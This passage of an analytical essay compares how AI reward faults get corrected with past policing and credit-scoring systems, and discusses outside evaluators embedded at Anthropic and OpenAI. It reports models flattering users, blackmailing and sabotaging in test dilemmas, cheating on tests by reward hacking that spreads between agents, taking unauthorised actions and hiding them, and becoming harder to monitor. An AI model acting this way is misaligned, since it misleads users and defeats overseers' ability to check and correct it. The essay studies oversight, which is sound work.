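The people on Pasco County's list had to sue because they were not customers of anyone who could change it. The settlement came 13 years after the program began. PredPol's customers were police departments, which mostly left because the software was no use to them. ChatGPT's users deal with the product directly, and when GPT-4o began to flatter them, enough complained that OpenAI acted within days.

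The best argument against relying on users is that many people enjoy flattery, as OpenAI's own trial of the update suggested. Users who object can switch only if a competitor has something better. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both companies' models had some trouble with sycophancy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

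Users also have less reason to complain when the harm falls on someone else. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not make ChatGPT worse for its subscribers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that allegation. Victims of this kind of harm depend on courts and regulators, as the families in Pasco County did.

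### Testing before release

A police department can't repeat the same day with a different map. The trials in Los Angeles came close by choosing between two maps at random, but 510 test days didn't settle whether the software prevented more crime than an analyst did. A developer can give two versions of a model identical tasks as often as it likes. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% cheating rate from a 4% one, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, it would need about 6,700 independent runs of each version, but these can all happen at once.

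Outsiders already do some of this testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests included deception, offensive hacking and laboratory planning. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Scheming research* says that in July 2026 it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with that model's pre-release checkpoints and with other recent OpenAI models. By contrast, nobody evaluated versions 2 through 5 of Chicago's list.

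Developers can also simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. After the 2025 exchange, Anthropic argued that such tests are likely to catch behavior that testing with real users would miss, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic also said that no single team can think of every useful scenario, which is a good reason to let competitors test each other's models. But the exchange covered only models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released, so it came too late to stop a release.

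Even a test before release may use the wrong version of a model. OpenAI ran some safety tests on near-final versions of its o1 model rather than the one it released, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*. The company's head of safety systems said the later changes were too minor to make the model much more intelligent. He may well have been right, but a small change can still alter how a model behaves. For example, each part of the GPT-4o update had looked harmless by itself.

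METR's founders had raised the same problem with GPT-4, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes their statement that, to judge the model's risky abilities reliably, evaluators would need to experiment on the final version, including by training it further themselves. Practice has since improved. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

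### Outsiders inside the companies

Reporters got PredPol's forecasts from an unsecured server, and Chicago released its scores only after a newspaper sued. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own Anthropic stock or depend on the company financially.

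OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms are as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo's come from thezvi's long quotations, and Transluce's from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

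| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts |
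| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports, with nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | A report on released models only |
| What the company can hold back | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
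| What they can say about redactions | They can object publicly without revealing the content | They can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions | They can say if the redactions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three, and Anthropic doesn't offer them to everyone. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

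METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run and the access the company has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal for assessing alignment. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She also said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.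 OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits matter because employees often know where the problems are. thezvi reports that three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired thought the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so they know how such a review works.

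In November, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

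McCandlish's reason is serious, and he said the study was separate from the embedded program, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the October terms. But even when an evaluator has the right to publish its conclusions, readers can be left with little besides its word, though that is still better than a company's. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

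Delaying publication can also weaken a finding. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in principles published in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. But if the developer releases a new model in the meantime, it can call the finding outdated, as Chicago's police did with RAND's study.

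### Comparison with a city inspector general

The Los Angeles inspector general had to work with unreliable patrol records. Embedded evaluators have much better material, including the models themselves, and can experiment on it. They can also report while a system is still in use. Chicago's inspector general published his findings after the police had shut the list down.

An inspector general has a more secure position than an AI evaluator, though. The Los Angeles police chief did not choose the inspector general and could not have ended the review by withdrawing an invitation, whereas AI companies decide which evaluators come in and what they can examine. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong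 social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.

The objection about staff may weaken with time, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The objection about authority is harder to answer, though the inspectors general didn't fully meet Gyges's standard either. They could recommend changes but not order them, and a month after the Los Angeles report came out, Chief Moore refused even to pause PredPol.

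Anthropic's arrangement improves on the recent past. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic apparently gave up some of that control during the negotiations, so pressure on these terms can work.

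The US government has also asked for outside auditors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment and keep the models out of systems they shouldn't enter. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

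The agreement is voluntary, and the president's AI task force did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. The announced deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting up controls, not for publishing the auditors' findings. OpenAI already says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the deadlines may add more at companies without such a program.

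### Someone to look and someone to act

These advantages help correct a reward only if people use them. OpenAI put off investigating the goblins for months, and it noticed that its models were exploiting an internal system only when the system crashed. Both faults could have been examined at any time, unlike unreported crimes in Oakland. Regular checks by people with enough time and no stake in the release date would make such delays less likely.

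Whoever finds a fault also has to reach someone who can change the reward. METR can publish a warning about a training run, but its announced terms don't let it stop the run. Transluce will give its complete findings, including any the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the evidence will at least reach people with a formal role in overseeing the company. Upstart's monitor had no such route, and only Upstart could decide whether to use the fairer model the monitor had found.

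## Why AI reward proxies may be harder to correct

Access to a model and the power to change it help only if somebody can tell good behavior from bad. In the urn model of policing, the forecast went wrong because officers visited some areas more than others, and discarding records in proportion to those visits corrected it. A reward model trained on a balanced sample can still be wrong if the people who judged the answers preferred the wrong ones.

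Suppose judges compare a correct answer with a flattering but mistaken one, and 60% of them choose the flattering one. The formula that turns choices into reward scores gives the flattering answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The measured share of judges who prefer it will usually be between 57% and 63% with 1,000 comparisons, and between 59.7% and 60.3% with 100,000. The extra comparisons make the developer more certain of the wrong lead but don't correct it. Reweighting the judgments won't help either, unless the developer already knows which judges to trust.

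Anthropic had a problem of this kind when it tried to stop its models from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how researchers generated practice dilemmas and trained a model on selected responses. The training worked less well when they selected responses that the company's reward model scored highly than when they had another AI model discard responses that showed misbehavior. The researchers think the reward model was poor at judging behavior in such situations. If so, selecting more responses the same way would have repeated the error.

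Police data have errors like this too. More crime reports would not have fixed the uneven reporting in Bogotá, but a survey of victims could measure it. Developers can also improve their judgments by hiring specialists, giving judges more time, or replacing opinions with tests where a task's result can be checked.

Many tasks don't have a result that a machine can check. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues that AI benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a machine can mark them as successes or failures, so the benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work. Automatic rewards have the same limitation. A developer can quickly find out whether a program runs, but may wait years to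 learn whether a research plan was good.

This gap may limit the danger when poor work is obvious, since people are then unlikely to give important open-ended work to a system that does it badly. The gap is less reassuring when the system has learned from human approval, because its bad advice may be hard to tell from good advice.

### Systems that can gain by changing their data

PredPol fitted its formula to past crimes and didn't try different patrols to see which made its predictions come true. Some AI training methods do something close to that kind of trial and error, even when the developer intends only to improve predictions.

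In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it learns more about its users, or because it changes them until their clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learning process doesn't respond to it. Ordinary training can hide the incentive to change users, because it corrects each prediction without taking later effects into account.

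A simple test checks whether a program's incentive to make its own task easier stays hidden. The program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is normally the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. If the program keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number, its error rises to about 1.25 on that number but falls to zero on the second, so it does better overall by making one prediction worse.

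Programs with ordinary training passed the test and almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often failed the test. The measure of success had not changed, but copies that had made their own future easier scored better, so the selection step kept them.

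The closest parallel in lending is a scoring company that chooses among formulas by AUC, which can favor a formula because its low scores cause defaults. This is roughly a manual version of population-based training. The company can make only a few comparisons because each takes years of repayment data, while a training run can make them continuously. An AI agent can also affect outcomes in far more ways than a credit score can.

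Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to rotate the programs through separate copies of the environment. If a program changed its environment, the next program got the benefit. This brought the bad behavior close to its normal level in the simple tests, although in one setting it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster.

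The researchers programmed recommendations to influence users in that simulation, so it can't show how strong the effect is on real readers. It does show that a more powerful training method can introduce a new fault even when the reward stays the same. The strongest reason for optimism is that developers can run simple tests like these before adopting a method. But the remedy failed in the recommender, which suggests that passing such tests won't always be enough.

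### Repairs that work only near the test

When FICO reduced the weight on medical debt, the change applied to every borrower scored with the new formula. By contrast, a developer training a language model shows it examples of better behavior and hopes that it will behave better in other situations too.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how well such repairs generalized. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaged research or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethical obligations lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

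However, this training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The developer would have been worse off in one respect, because a low score on the dilemmas was no longer a useful warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

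A different set of examples generalized better. In these, a user had an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had nothing to gain from misbehaving. This data set reduced misbehavior on the dilemmas as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas did, at about one twenty-eighth the size. It also gave the best overall result in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

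Another approach was to train on documents about that statement and on stories of AI systems behaving well. One version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence for the argument from continual correction. Anthropic found a fault, learned that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and developed a fix that also worked outside the original test. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Teaching a model reasons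 seems to work better than teaching it the answers to a test, but Anthropic can't yet rely on this method.

New tests also keep turning up other failures. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, and that several later Claude models never did so in the original test. A follow-up study in summer 2026 looked for other misconduct in models from several developers. In one research scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorized steps in 19 of 20 runs and hid them in 11. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to produce failures, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Gemini's behavior shows why zero failures on an old test is weak evidence about a new situation, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic's repair failed.

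### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents often work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's cheating can affect the others without any retraining. By contrast, a fault in Pasco County's list of offenders could not spread to Chicago's list.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. They could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized that test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled each submission as accepted or rejected.

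The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
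| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may cheat because an "accepted" label works as permission, and because the cheat shows them a method that passes when every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

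Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, with no labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Some of the results support a more optimistic view of correction. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. The number was 12 after one warning and two after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating in the networks also didn't carry over to the next problem, where all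 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In another experiment, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat did carry over to a second problem. Agents started that problem in the same conversation but with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This suggests that starting a new conversation removes most of the effect.

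All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often such an outbreak would start in ordinary work. The models' weights also didn't change. If accepted cheats entered the data for the next model, the effect might last longer, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, but that is untested.

### Faults that reviewers may miss

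In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

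A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited ability becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Similarly, PredPol's forecasts probably did little harm in Plainfield because officers ignored them, but the lack of harm was not evidence that the forecasts were sound.

The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but required no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

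Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems missed an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 records of model runs and found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

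The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result of such a thorough search supports the optimist's view, although Claude might overlook conduct that it would excuse in itself.

Reviewers are also losing models' written reasoning as a source of evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In response, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing ways to monitor what happens inside the model.

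A capable system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Even if it doesn't, good results are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on various alignment tests, but it's hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Ordinary oversights can also last a long time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This was a gap in a safeguard rather than a faulty reward, but it lasted eleven months at a company that puts unusual effort into safety.

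### When there may be no second round

Many of the people harmed by police departments and lenders never got back what they had lost, and some effects of redlining were still measurable in 2010. But people could still change the law, drop the software or rewrite the formula. An AI system that took control from people, or helped to kill a very large number of them, might leave nobody able to correct it.

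A good average record of correction isn't enough if one failure can end the process. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems develop ten serious faults over the years, and developers have a 90% chance of repairing each one before it causes a catastrophe. If the faults are independent, the chance of repairing all ten in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. By contrast, a lender that fixed nine of its ten worst errors would have an excellent record and could keep working on the tenth.

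Optimists such as Shah reply that smaller failures should come first and give developers time to respond. This has been true so far. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, the model's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic was able to investigate these failures.

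Other research suggests that AI failures may be the kind people notice. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper by Anthropic researchers who gave models the same problems many times. On harder tasks, the models' mistakes became more scattered. The researchers therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Scattered mistakes should produce many small accidents before a large one. Kinne objects that the method needs tasks with known right answers, so we can't learn much from it about open-ended work. An industrial accident can also be irreversible.

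Small failures are a useful warning only if weaker systems have the same faults as stronger ones. In the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, population-based training caused more change in users than ordinary training only once the program's accuracy passed 60%. Below that, it caused less, so a developer who tested a weak version would have concluded that population-based training was safer.

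One toy simulation can't show that this is common. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. That experience is weaker evidence if the next model differs sharply from the last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub likewise considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

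The warning also has to come early enough to act on. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If the pace doubles, a fault that would have shown up a year before it became dangerous shows up six months before. That is still enough time for OpenAI's four-month goblin repair, but not for the twelve years it took to make a newer credit score available for most mortgages.

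People may not even agree that a warning has arrived. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date.

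People disagree about how much time is left. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls such a short timetable an outlier even among people who worry about these risks, and notes that many of those people's premises are hotly contested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter real-world tasks than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If that is right, developers have more time to learn from small failures.

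Los Angeles's police chief refused to pause PredPol while someone evaluated it, but AI developers have at least begun to slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.
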